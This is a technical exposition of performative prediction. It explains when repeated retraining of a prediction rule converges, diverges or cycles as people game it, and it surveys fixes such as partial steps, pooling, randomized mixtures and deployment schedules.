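A refit is a *contraction* if it shrinks the distance between any two rules to at most ρ times what it was, for some constant ρ < 1. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeated refitting then settles at a single stable point. It settles because each change of rule is at most ρ times as large as the one before, so the changes add up to a finite total. There can't be two stable points, because a refit would have to leave both in place while also bringing them closer together.

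In the proof, β only limits how much the slope changes when the data change. A penalty on large weights adds curvature without affecting that limit, so it can turn an unstable problem into a stable one. If the institution in the weight example adds a penalty of λθ² to its loss, the refit becomes θ(t+1) = (a − kθ(t))/(1 + λ). With k = 1.5 and λ = 1, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by −0.75, so retraining settles, but at a weight of 0.286, which is only half the proxy's measured value there (0.571). Anagnostides and colleagues warn that heavier penalties can eliminate the meaningful stable points altogether.

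Institutions also work with samples, and for that case Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence only if ρ is below one half, and only to within a chosen tolerance of the stable point. The number of records their guarantee requires grows very quickly with the number of variables per record. If each record has ten features and an outcome, halving the tolerance multiplies the required number of records by about 2 to the power 11, or 2,048. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an institution may need far fewer records in practice.

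### How retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues also show that each of the theorem's assumptions is necessary by constructing a case where retraining fails without it.

If the data react too strongly, retraining can diverge without oscillating. In their example, the outcome is 1 + εθ and the loss is the squared error, so ρ = ε. This is the weight example with a = 1 and a plus sign in place of the minus, as when a forecast makes its own outcome more likely. With ε = 1 and a starting rule of 0, the rules are 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., and no stable point exists because θ can't equal 1 + θ. With ε = 1.5, the rules are 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125, .... A stable point exists at −2, but every refit moves the rule further away from it. The stability ratio ρ is the same whether agents reinforce the rule or undermine it, so ρ alone can't be used to tell whether the rule will diverge in one direction or oscillate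 with growing swings.

Repeated retraining may have no stable point to converge to if the data jump in response to small changes in the deployed rule. Suppose that θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is again (y − θ)², and the outcome y is 0 when θ is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. Deploying 1 produces an outcome of 0, so the institution refits to 0, which produces an outcome of 1. The rules keep alternating between 1 and 0, and the loss is 1 in every round, the highest possible. The performative optimum is to deploy one half and stop retraining, which gives a loss of 0.25. This response map has no finite sensitivity, because a tiny change in θ around one half moves the outcome by a whole unit.

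Jumps like this one can rule out a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one always exists if the sensitivity is finite, however large, as long as the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters are bounded. In the weight example with k = 1.5 and bounds of 0 and 1, the stable point is still 0.4, but retraining oscillates around it.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can cycle at any sensitivity above zero. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the data respond as y = 0.01θ. If the institution starts at θ = 0.3, then y = 0.003, and retraining picks θ = −1 to minimize the loss. That changes y to −0.01, so the next retraining picks θ = 1, which changes y to 0.01. The rule then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, although y never moves by more than 0.02. The swings are large because a linear loss has its minimum at one of the limits whenever y is not zero,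 however small y is.

Retraining can also cycle when the loss is curved but has a kink. In another of the paper's examples, the swing widens as agents become less responsive, with the rule jumping between 2 and −5 at a sensitivity of 0.1 and between 2 and −50 at 0.01.

A common loss in strategic classification has defects similar to those of these artificial-looking constructions. The earlier applicants have scores from 0 to 10, are qualified from 6 upwards, and can profitably add up to 2 points. Suppose the institution learns afterwards who was qualified and always picks the threshold, in steps of 0.1, that makes the fewest errors on the latest scores. At a threshold of 6, unqualified applicants from 4 upwards raise their scores to exactly 6, so the refit moves the threshold to 6.1 to exclude them. Everyone who can still reach the new threshold does so, and the next refit moves it to 6.2.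 The threshold stops rising at 7, where the applicants who have raised their scores to 7 include as many qualified ones, originally from 6 to 7, as unqualified ones, originally from 5 to 6. The institution now gets 10% of decisions wrong, while a threshold of 8 would get none wrong.

Whether retraining stops at 7 depends on how the institution breaks ties. Nobody's score lies between 5 and 7, so every threshold in that gap makes the same number of errors on the data. An institution that changes its rule only for a measurable gain stays at 7. If its software places the threshold in the middle of the gap, the threshold returns to 6 and starts rising again. The score distribution shifts gradually, by at most 0.4 in earth mover's distance per point of threshold. The problem is the loss, a count of errors that jumps at some thresholds and is flat between them, so it has neither smoothness nor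 curvature.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on their simulated lender, whose applicants can change three of ten features. They used 18,357 credit records from a public data competition, in which 45% of the borrowers had defaulted, and rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1. The lender used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default, with a penalty on large weights. Applicants had quadratic costs, which give the linear response x − εθ. In WhyNot, a Python package that includes the simulator, applicants start each response from their original records, so gaming does not accumulate.

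Perdomo and colleagues tried sensitivities ε of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. They set the curvature γ to 1,000 divided by the number of records, about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027 for the theorem to apply. Only 0.01 met the condition. At that sensitivity, a weight of 1 leads applicants to move a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation, so in this experiment the theorem covers only applicants who barely react. At a sensitivity of 1, the same weight leads them to move the feature by a full standard deviation.

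Retraining converged within a few rounds when the sensitivity was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could game, the lender's weights settled close to the performative optimum at small sensitivities and kept oscillating at large ones. Because the applicants' reactions are simulated, the experiment can't show which case is closer to what a real lender would see.

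The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a problem with ρ above 1 may still converge. Suppose agents in the weight example with k = 0.5 also change another recorded detail that doesn't affect the loss, by 3 for every unit of weight. The earth mover's distance counts that movement, so the sensitivity rises to about 3.04 and ρ rises with it. But the sequence of weights doesn't change and still converges to 0.667. In the simulation, when the lender took one small step towards a better rule each round instead of refitting fully, none of the four sensitivities met the corresponding condition, but the weights still converged when the sensitivity was small.

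### Reacting to predictions instead of parameters

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is usually not convex in the parameters. But the same loss is often strongly convex in the predictions. The squared error, for example, has the same curvature in the prediction whatever the model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses this to prove convergence under a different condition, that the data depend on the model only through its predictions. This condition is also more realistic, since two networks with different parameters but identical predictions treat every applicant the same way.

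Their condition is

√(Cε) × M/γ < 1.

Here γ and M are the curvature and steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction, and C limits how much rarer any kind of case can become once the model is in use. The sensitivity ε now limits the *chi-squared divergence* between the distributions that two models produce, relative to the average squared difference between the models' predictions. This divergence compares the probability of each possible case under the two distributions, and it is infinite if one distribution contains cases that never occur in the other.

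This requirement is much stricter than a limit on the earth mover's distance. The lender simulation of Perdomo and colleagues violates it, because each simulated applicant moves to feature values that nobody had before. But Mofakhami and colleagues show that such a limit is not enough for their theorem. In their counterexample, the institution multiplies a feature by a number, and agents shift the feature in proportion to that number. The loss is lowest when the old multiplier times the new one equals 3.75. Retraining therefore moves a multiplier of 1.5 to 2.5 and then back to 1.5, and it keeps alternating forever however low the sensitivity is.

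The theorem was tested on a simulated lender that rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a fixed baseline r. Rejected applicants swap the features they can change for those of another applicant picked at random. For neural networks, the condition becomes 2(1 − r)/r < 1, which holds when r is above two thirds. A small network with six hidden units converged at baselines of 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem predicts, and so did networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The theorem guarantees only that a network ends up near the stable classifier, at a distance that depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictions.

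This result extends the theory to modern models, but the example that satisfies its conditions is mild. Every applicant, however safe, must have a rejection probability above two thirds, so most of the reshuffling does not depend on the model's predictions. Rejected applicants also draw new features at random rather than seeking those the model rewards.

### When no fast method finds the stable point

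In the weight example with k = 1.5, retraining does not reach the stable point, although it is easy to compute directly as a/(1 + k). In January 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that no such shortcut is likely to exist in general.

They show that finding even an approximately stable point is *PPAD-hard* when ρ is barely above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding it may take impractically long. The search is like following a one-way street from its start through a vast network in which every junction has at most one street in and one street out. The route must end somewhere, but reaching the end may mean passing an astronomical number of junctions. The best-known problem in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Researchers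 think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, but nobody has proved that it can't.

Finding a stable point can be hard even with a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the rule, as in the weight example with many weights, where gaming one proxy also changes the measured value of others. Without limits on the weights, finding the stable point would only mean solving linear equations. The difficulty comes from limits, such as a requirement that each weight lie between 0 and 1. Each weight at a stable point is then at its lower limit, at its upper limit or somewhere between them, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations for 20 weights. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard under other reasonable limits on the parameters, such as one on the overall size of the weights.

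The more precision the institution wants, the closer to ρ = 1 hard cases exist. For a tolerance of 0.001, some have ρ no higher than about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an algorithm that stays fast for ρ slightly above 1, where retraining has no guarantee, but only when ρ exceeds 1 by far less than the tolerance.

In a separate result, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that any procedure that learns about the response map by refitting may need exponentially many refits to find a stable point. This bound doesn't depend on PPAD problems being hard, so a faster computer or a better algorithm wouldn't help. Both results concern the worst case, so an institution with only a few weights, or whose agents respond in a simple way, may still find a stable point easily.

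Anagnostides and colleagues prove a different kind of hardness for strategic classification, which concerns the performative optimum rather than the stable point. Finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard for general costs, so an institution might settle for a local optimum, a classifier that it can't improve by changing its decision on any single point. Finding one is *PLS-hard*. PLS is a class of problems in which small improvements must eventually run out, but possibly only after exponentially many steps. An institution that fixes one decision at a time could therefore keep improving its classifier for an impractically long time before reaching a local optimum.

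## Can smaller, averaged or randomized updates stop the cycle?

An institution whose retraining overshoots rarely knows how strongly agents will respond, so it can't compute the stable point directly. It can instead move only part of the way to the refitted rule, fit the rule to old data as well as new, or draw its rule at random from those it has already used.

### Moving part of the way

Let η (eta) be the fraction of the distance to the refitted weight that the institution covers in one update, so that a full refit has η = 1. In the weight example the update becomes

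θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η × (a − kθ(t) − θ(t)),

and each update multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 − η(1 + k). The weight converges if this number lies between −1 and 1, which means that η has to be below 2/(1 + k). The table uses a = 1 and k = 3, where the stable point is 0.25, and starts from a weight of 1:

| Round | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
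| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 3 | −20 | −0.5 | 0.088 | 0.25 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 61 | 1 | 0.347 | 0.25 | 0.347 |

The institution needs only an upper limit on k to choose a safe step. A step of 0.1, for example, works for every k below 19. Such a small step is slow if gaming turns out to be mild. With k = 0.5, cutting the distance by a factor of 100 takes 29 updates at η = 0.1, compared with 7 full refits. A step can also become too large later. If the cost of gaming halves and k rises from 3 to 6, each update with a step of 0.4 multiplies the distance by −1.8, and the weight diverges.

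Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, analyze the same idea for rules with many parameters. In *repeated gradient descent*, the institution measures the slope of the average loss on the data that the current rule has produced, then moves the rule a small distance downhill. They prove that this converges at a linear rate if the stability ratio ρ is below 1, with a fixed step size of

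(γ − εβ) / (2(1 + ε²)β²).

Perdomo and colleagues had required ε to be below γ/(γ + β), which in the weight example means k below 0.5 rather than below 1. With k = 0.5, the formula gives a step size of 0.1. Since the slope of (y − θ)² is 2(θ − y), each step moves the weight a fifth of the way to its refitted value. This multiplies the distance to the stable point by 0.7, compared with the theorem's bound of 0.95.

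Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can fail for every choice of step sizes once ρ reaches 1. Small steps converge in the table, even though ρ is 3, because the data respond in a different direction. In their counterexample the outcome is 1 + εθ, so the data move in the same direction as the rule. With ε = 1.5, a partial step multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 + 0.5η, which is above 1 for any positive η. Small steps therefore prevent overshooting, but they only slow a rule that keeps moving away in one direction. Gaming usually lowers a proxy's value as its weight rises, and small steps work in that case. With many parameters, both kinds of response can occur together. Because finding a stable point is PPAD-hard for ρ above 1, no schedule of steps is likely to find one quickly in every case.

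### Refitting to old data as well

An institution can avoid choosing a step size by fitting each new rule to all the data it has collected so far. With a = 1 and k = 3 again, if the proxy starts with zero weight, its measured value is 1. The institution sets the weight to 1, and gaming pushes the measured value down to −2. The newest data alone would give a weight of −2, but the institution uses the average of 1 and −2, which is −0.5. At that weight the measured value is 2.5, and the average of all three values is 0.5. The next average is 0.25, the stable point, and the weight stays there.

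Pooling works because it takes progressively smaller steps. The newest of t equally large datasets moves the average by 1/t of the difference, so pooling is a partial step with η = 1/t. With k = 3, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by 1 − 4/t, which gives −3, −1, −1/3 and 0 for the first four refits. The steps eventually become small enough for any k, but the early ones can be far too large. With k = 9, the weight swings as far as −12.5 and 12.7 before it reaches the stable point of 0.1, so the institution would need to limit its weights in the meantime. Pooling also slows convergence when refitting to the newest data would already converge. With k = 0.5, ten refits to the newest data shrink the distance by a factor of about 1,000, while ten pooled refits shrink it by a factor of about 100. Pooling also assumes that old data still show how agents respond, which stops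 being true when agents get better at gaming.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study the whole family of methods that fit the next rule to a weighted combination of earlier datasets, with weights that add up to 1. They call these methods *affine risk minimizers*. These methods have the same stable points as ordinary retraining.

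In the weight example, fitting to the last n datasets in equal parts converges whenever k is below n. With k = 3, the weight therefore settles if n is four but keeps cycling if n is three. The general guarantee is much weaker because it must cover every response map that meets its assumptions. Khorsandi and colleagues start from the condition of Mofakhami and colleagues for data that depend on a model's predictions. They define sensitivity slightly differently, which removes the factor C, so retraining on the newest data converges if √ε × M/γ is below 1. They then prove that fitting to the average of the last two datasets converges for values of this ratio up to about 1.155, provided that C is close to 1. They also have a proof for longer windows, but a window of two gave the best bound.

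They also prove limits on what any weighting can achieve. Under the assumptions of the original convergence theorem, there are problems where retraining on the newest data shrinks the distance by a factor of only ρ per round, so the theorem's rate is exact. No combination of old datasets can guarantee a better factor than ρ/2. The proof constructs a problem with very many parameters, in which each deployment reveals how the data respond in just one more direction. However the institution weights its data, the directions still unrevealed after t rounds leave an error proportional to at least (ρ/2)^t. When ρ = 0.9, this limit leaves open the possibility of cutting the distance by a factor of 100 in as few as 6 rounds, while ordinary retraining can take 44. Under the prediction-based condition, the best possible factor is about 0.42 times the ratio √ε × M/γ.

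Khorsandi and colleagues tested different windows of past datasets on the simulated lender whose rejected applicants draw new features at random. They measured how much a rule's loss changes when applicants react to its release, averaged over 500 runs. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and some of the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows gave further but shrinking gains, and using half of all past datasets worked about as well as using all of them. Any method that changes its rule slowly tends to do well on this measure, so the results are better evidence of stability than of accuracy.

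### Drawing the rule at random

Partial steps and pooling can't converge to a stable point if none exists. In the earlier squared-loss example with no stable point, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once θ reaches one half. Such jumps are common where a threshold triggers an action. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps for students whose predicted chance falls below a cutoff.

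Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the institution randomize. The institution draws a rule from a *mixture*, which is a list of rules with a probability for each, and agents react to the rule it deploys. Each rule's loss is measured on the data that rule brings about. The mixture is *stable* if no single fixed rule would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the same data.

Suppose the institution deploys 0.5 half of the time and 0.49 the other half. The outcome is 0 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.49, so half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. The best fixed rule for those data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture has a loss of about 0.255, so it is almost stable, and it gets closer to stable as the lower rule approaches 0.5. An even mixture of 0 and 1, the rules that retraining produces, is not stable. Its loss is 1, because each rule is as wrong as possible about its own data,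 while a fixed rule of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

To find stable mixtures in general, Farina and Perdomo use *no-regret* algorithms, which make decisions round after round against an opponent. In each round t the algorithm picks a rule θ(t), and the opponent, who sees the choice, then picks the loss function for that round. After T rounds,

Regret(T) = total loss of the rules picked − total loss of the best single rule in hindsight.

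An algorithm has no regret if Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. Suppose that an institution deploys every rule such an algorithm picks, and after each deployment gives the algorithm one example from the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all T rules is then stable to within Regret(T)/T in expectation, for any response map at all. The argument has three steps:

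1. Agents who react to a deployed rule are one kind of opponent, so the no-regret guarantee covers them.
2. On the examples that the institution observes, the deployed rules therefore lose on average at most Regret(T)/T more than any fixed rule would have lost.
3. Each example is a fresh draw from D(θ(t)), so the gaps between observed and expected losses average out to zero. Replacing observed losses with expected ones in step 2 gives the definition of a stable mixture.

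There is no condition on ρ because the definition compares rules only on data that the deployed rules have already produced. The PPAD-hardness result does not apply because it concerns single rules.

Pooling is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. Its regret is at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2γ), where G is the steepest slope of the loss. In the example without a stable point, pooling from a starting rule of 0 gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. After 100 rounds, the average loss of these rules is about 0.275, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed rule. The difference of 0.025 is below the bound, which is about 0.056 per round. The mixture also approaches the performative optimum, which is one half in this example.

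Gradient descent with shrinking steps has no regret for any convex loss, even one without curvature, but its bound on the average regret falls only in proportion to 1/√T. The number of variables per record affects this bound only through the size of the gradients and of the set of allowed rules. The earlier guarantee for retraining on samples needed a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

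The argument also works for several institutions that score the same people, such as competing lenders. If every lender runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the record of their joint choices is a stable mixture however many lenders there are. An earlier theorem that Farina and Perdomo cite guarantees convergence only if the squares of the institutions' stability ratios add up to less than 1, so it does not cover four lenders with a ratio of 0.5 each.

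### Limits of stable mixtures

The convergence theorem for mixtures of rules requires a convex loss. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows this with the loss 1 − (y − θ)² and an outcome that always equals the rule, y = θ. Every rule then has a loss of 1 on its own data, the highest possible. For any mixture, switching to the fixed rule 0 or the fixed rule 1 would lower the average loss on the same data by at least 0.25, so no mixture is close to stable. Like the original convergence theorem, this one therefore doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex.

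The institution must also be able to use a mixture. The theorem assumes that agents react to the rule drawn, as students do when they get help because of a prediction about them. Applicants who know only the odds would base their preparation on those odds, so their data would no longer follow D(θ) for the rule drawn. Identical applicants may also face different rules at different times, and the institution has to keep switching between rules forever, since only the probabilities are stable.

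A stable rule or mixture can still be a poor one, as in the coin example with no natural lean. In the weight example with k = 3, partial steps and pooling both lead to a weight of 0.25, where the proxy has lost three quarters of its original value as evidence. Sometimes the stable point is optimal. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe an app that forecasts travel time on a route. A longer forecast keeps drivers away, which shortens the trip. In their model the stable forecast is exactly right on both sunny and rainy days, so no other forecast has a lower loss. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions make stable rules optimal in general.

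### How often to release a new rule

The methods so far deploy a rule in every round. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues separate updating a rule from deploying it, because only deployment changes the data. In *greedy deployment*, the institution collects one example, takes one gradient step and releases the result. In *lazy deployment*, it collects many examples under the same deployed rule, takes a gradient step for each and releases only the final result.

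Both schedules converge to the stable point if ρ is below 1. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from it falls in proportion to 1/n after n releases, the same rate as when the data don't react. The reaction increases the constant, because the curvature γ in the usual formula becomes γ − εβ, which equals γ(1 − ρ). After many releases the bound is inversely proportional to the square of γ(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.9 it is 100 times as large as without the reaction.

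Under lazy deployment, the institution collects more examples before each new release. If their number grows like n^p, the squared distance falls roughly like 1/n^p. The table shows what it takes to reduce the expected squared distance to 0.0001, leaving out constant factors:

| Schedule | Releases | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, p = 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
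| Lazy, p = 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, p = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

The figure of 10 releases is too low when agents react strongly. Lazy deployment imitates full retraining, so its guaranteed convergence can't be faster than a factor of ρ per release, however many examples the institution collects. At ρ = 0.9, that means 44 releases.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared greedy and lazy deployment on simulated data. In one experiment, the institution estimated an average that rose with its own published estimate. Greedy deployment did better when this effect was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong. Schedules with few examples per release made faster progress at first, while those with many got closer to the stable point in the long run and needed far fewer releases.

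In the credit-scoring simulation, greedy deployment did better than lazy deployment at a sensitivity of 0.001, which is within the theory's limit of about 0.011. At a sensitivity of 100, far outside that limit, lazy deployment did much better, and larger values of p improved it further. The second result is weaker evidence because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose the step sizes for it partly by trial and error.

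When agents react strongly, greedy deployment can be safer than lazy deployment. In the weight example with k = 3, greedy deployment takes small steps and converges, while lazy deployment that trains to completion between releases amounts to full retraining and diverges.

### The fewest possible releases

Greedy deployment is also impractical for most institutions. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a large social media platform that may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In their September 2026 paper, they ask how few releases are enough to find a stable mixture. Their method works by elimination:

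1. The institution deploys a rule and collects a batch of data.
2. It estimates the slope of the average loss on that batch, treating the data as fixed. The slope shows on which side of the deployed rule the better-fitting rules lie, and the institution discards the other side.
3. It deploys a rule from near the middle of what remains, and repeats these steps until the remaining region is tiny.
4. It computes, without any further releases, the probabilities that make a stable mixture of the rules it has deployed.

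With a single parameter, this method repeatedly halves the range of candidate rules. In the example without a stable point, the institution first deploys 0.5 and gets an outcome of 0, so it discards everything above 0.5. It then deploys 0.25, gets 1, and discards everything below 0.25. The next three rules, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.46875, all produce an outcome of 1. After these five releases, an even mixture of 0.5 and 0.46875 is within 0.016 of being stable, while pooling was still 0.025 away after 100 rounds.

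Like the no-regret theorem, the method makes no assumption about the response map. With d parameters, it needs about d × log(1/tolerance) releases, up to smaller factors. For 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70 releases, ignoring constants, compared with about a million under the bound for gradient descent on a general convex loss. Each release needs a batch of roughly 1/tolerance² examples, or 1/tolerance if the loss is strongly convex.

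Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small. They construct problems in which deploying a rule gives exactly as much information as one query in a standard optimization problem, for which other researchers had already proved a minimum number of queries. The paper reports no experiments.

If ρ is at most 1, the institution doesn't need to randomize, because the average of the rules in the mixture is stable to within the same tolerance. The number of releases needed doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas retraining gets slower. The guarantee means that no other rule would have a much lower loss on the current data, but near ρ = 1 the average can still be far from the exact stable point.

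An institution can make few releases because it has to wait for people to react to each one. More computers can speed up fitting a rule, but they can't shorten this wait. In the Nairobi experiment, people who had seen the weights reacted within about six days. A lender must also wait to see who repays. At three releases a month, 70 releases take about two years, and at one a quarter they take more than 17. If an institution releases rules faster than agents react, it collects data from people who are still adjusting to earlier rules, and D(θ) no longer describes those data.

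## What happens when agents adapt gradually?

The guarantees so far assume that agents finish reacting to a rule before the institution collects its next data. But applicants may need months to build up a credit history, and some hear about a new rule long before others. If the institution retrains in the meantime, its data reflect earlier rules as well as the current one. This lag can stop retraining from converging, but it can also cause convergence that would not otherwise happen.

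### Data that depend on earlier data

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the response map D(θ) with a *transition map* Tr(d; θ), which takes the current data distribution d and the deployed rule θ and returns the next distribution. In each round, the institution deploys θ(t), the population moves from d(t−1) to

d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t)),

and the institution refits its rule to d(t). The model of Perdomo and colleagues is the special case in which the next distribution depends only on θ.

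A rule can no longer be stable by itself, because the same rule may meet different data at different times. Brown and colleagues therefore define a *stable pair*, a distribution d and a rule θ that meet two conditions:

1. If the institution keeps deploying θ, the distribution stays at d.
2. No other rule has a lower loss on d.

Under the first condition agents have stopped adapting, and under the second the institution has no reason to retrain.

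To prove convergence, they limit how far the data can move. The transition map has *joint sensitivity* ε if, for any two distributions d and d′ and any two rules θ and θ′,

distance between Tr(d; θ) and Tr(d′; θ′) ≤ ε × (distance between d and d′ + distance between θ and θ′).

The model requires ε to be below 1, which ensures that the data settle whenever the institution keeps its rule fixed. Without this limit, the data could alternate between two distributions forever, even if the rule never changed.

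For retraining to converge, Brown and colleagues also need ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1, where β and γ are the smoothness and curvature of the loss. Suppose two institutions start with different data and different rules, and the two differences add up to Δ. After agents react, the data differ by at most εΔ, so the refitted rules differ by at most (β/γ)εΔ. The total difference is now at most ε(1 + β/γ)Δ. If this factor is below 1, the institutions move closer together every round and end at the same stable pair.

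This condition is stricter than the earlier one, εβ/γ < 1, and Brown and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters. The loss is (y − θ)², so β/γ = 1, and the outcome moves from y to 1 + εy + εθ. With ε = 0.6, which meets the earlier condition, retraining from a rule of 1 gives rules of 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on without limit. If the outcome moved to 1 + 0.6θ regardless of its previous value, the rules would be 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and so on, converging to 2.5.

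Memory makes stability harder to achieve here because the effects of a rule accumulate. If the institution held θ fixed, the outcome would settle at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so the long-run sensitivity is 1.5, even though the outcome moves by only 0.6 per unit of θ in a single round. In general, a joint sensitivity of ε allows a long-run sensitivity of up to ε/(1 − ε). Substituting this bound for ε in the original stability ratio gives the new condition, since εβ/((1 − ε)γ) < 1 exactly when ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

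The institution could avoid fitting to data from a population in transition by keeping each rule in place until the population has nearly settled, then refitting. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges, but their bound on the number of rounds is worse than the one for retraining every round. They also prove that stable and optimal rules lie close together when ε is small. They define the optimal rule as the one with the lowest loss once the population has settled in response to it. As Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it, this definition assumes that the institution deploys a single model permanently, so it ignores any gain from deliberately varying the rule while agents lag behind.

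### Closing a fraction of the gap

One of the transition maps that Brown and colleagues propose has *geometric decay*:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

In every step, the data move a fraction δ of the way to the full response D(θ), and the influence of older rules fades by a factor of 1 − δ. The *adaptation rate* δ is 1 when agents react at once. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, interpret δ as the share of the population that becomes aware of the current rule in each step. They also note that if the institution leaves the rule alone for n steps, the data keep a share (1 − δ)^n of their old distribution. Agents therefore close a fraction

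φ = 1 − (1 − δ)^n

of the gap. With δ = 0.2, they close 20% of it in one step, 49% in three and 74% in six.

This is enough to work out how the speed of agents affects the weight example, in which a proxy's measured value falls to a − kθ once agents have fully responded to its weight θ. Suppose the institution retrains every n steps and always sets the weight to the value it has just measured:

1. At the moment of retraining, the weight and the measured value are both θ.
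2. Over the next n steps, agents push the measured value towards a − kθ and close a fraction φ of the gap.
3. The institution therefore measures θ + φ(a − kθ − θ), and this is its next weight.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point a/(1 + k) by

1 − φ(1 + k).

The formula is the same as for an institution that moves only a fraction η of the way to its refitted weight, with φ in place of η. Slow agents damp the oscillation just as such an institution does, because a full refit to data from partly adjusted agents moves the weight only part of the way. Retraining converges only if φ is below 2/(1 + k).

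With a = 1 and k = 3, the stable point is 0.25 and the limit on φ is one half. The table shows what happens when agents close a fifth of the gap per step:

| Steps between retrainings | Fraction of gap closed | Error multiplied by | Steps to cut the error by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.44 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −0.95 | 282 |
| 4 | 0.59 | −1.36 | never |
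| 6 | 0.74 | −1.95 | never |

An institution that retrains every step approaches the stable point smoothly. If it waits three steps between retrainings, it overshoots and barely converges, and if it waits four, it diverges.

If the institution keeps its weight between 0 and 1 and retrains every six steps, the weight alternates permanently between 0 and about 0.62 instead of settling near 0.25. At a weight of 0.62, agents game the proxy so much that after six steps its measured value is −0.46, so the institution sets the weight to 0, its minimum. Agents then gradually stop gaming, and after six more steps the measured value is back at 0.62.

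The same numbers apply when agents speed up while the institution keeps to its schedule. Suppose the institution retrains every week and agents close a fifth of the gap per week, so each retraining cuts the error to a fifth. If agents learn to do in one week what used to take them four, they close 59% of the gap between retrainings, and each retraining multiplies the error by −1.36. The cost of gaming is unchanged and the stable point is still 0.25, but the institution can no longer reach it by retraining weekly. It would have to retrain four times as often to restore the old behavior.

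For k above 1, the longest interval that still converges is just under

ln((k + 1)/(k − 1)) / ln(1/(1 − δ))

steps. For k = 3 the top of this fraction is ln 2, so the institution must retrain before agents have gone half of the way. With δ = 0.2, that is 3.1 steps. If gaming gets cheaper and k doubles to 6, the limit falls to 1.5 steps, so only retraining every step still converges. At k = 9 the limit is exactly one step, and even an institution that retrains every step cycles. Cheaper gaming and faster agents therefore both shorten the time that the institution has.

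If k is below 1, however, the limit on φ is above 1, so retraining converges on any schedule, no matter how fast agents adapt. Their speed affects convergence only for a metric that would cycle if they responded in full.

The institution can detect approaching instability by watching its own weights. When agents close less than 1/(1 + k) of the gap between retrainings, the weight moves steadily in one direction. When they close more, it oscillates, and the faster agents adapt, the more slowly the oscillations shrink.

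The convergence theorem for transition maps doesn't cover this case. With squared loss, it requires a joint sensitivity below one half, but with δ = 0.2 the joint sensitivity is at least 0.8, the share of the data carried over from one step to the next. Retraining at every step still converges quickly. Agents in the weight example undermine the rule, so carried-over data make the correction smaller, but the theorem must also cover agents who reinforce the rule, where carried-over data add to the next change.

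### Groups that learn at different rates

Some groups often learn of a new rule before others do. Brown and colleagues model this with several groups of equal size. The first reacts to the current rule, the second to the previous one, the third to the one before that, and so on. The groups differ only in how old their information is.

An institution that knows the number of groups could wait to retrain until all of them have adapted to the latest rule. Brown and colleagues compare this with retraining every round and prove that both methods converge to the same rule if the stability ratio ρ is below 1.

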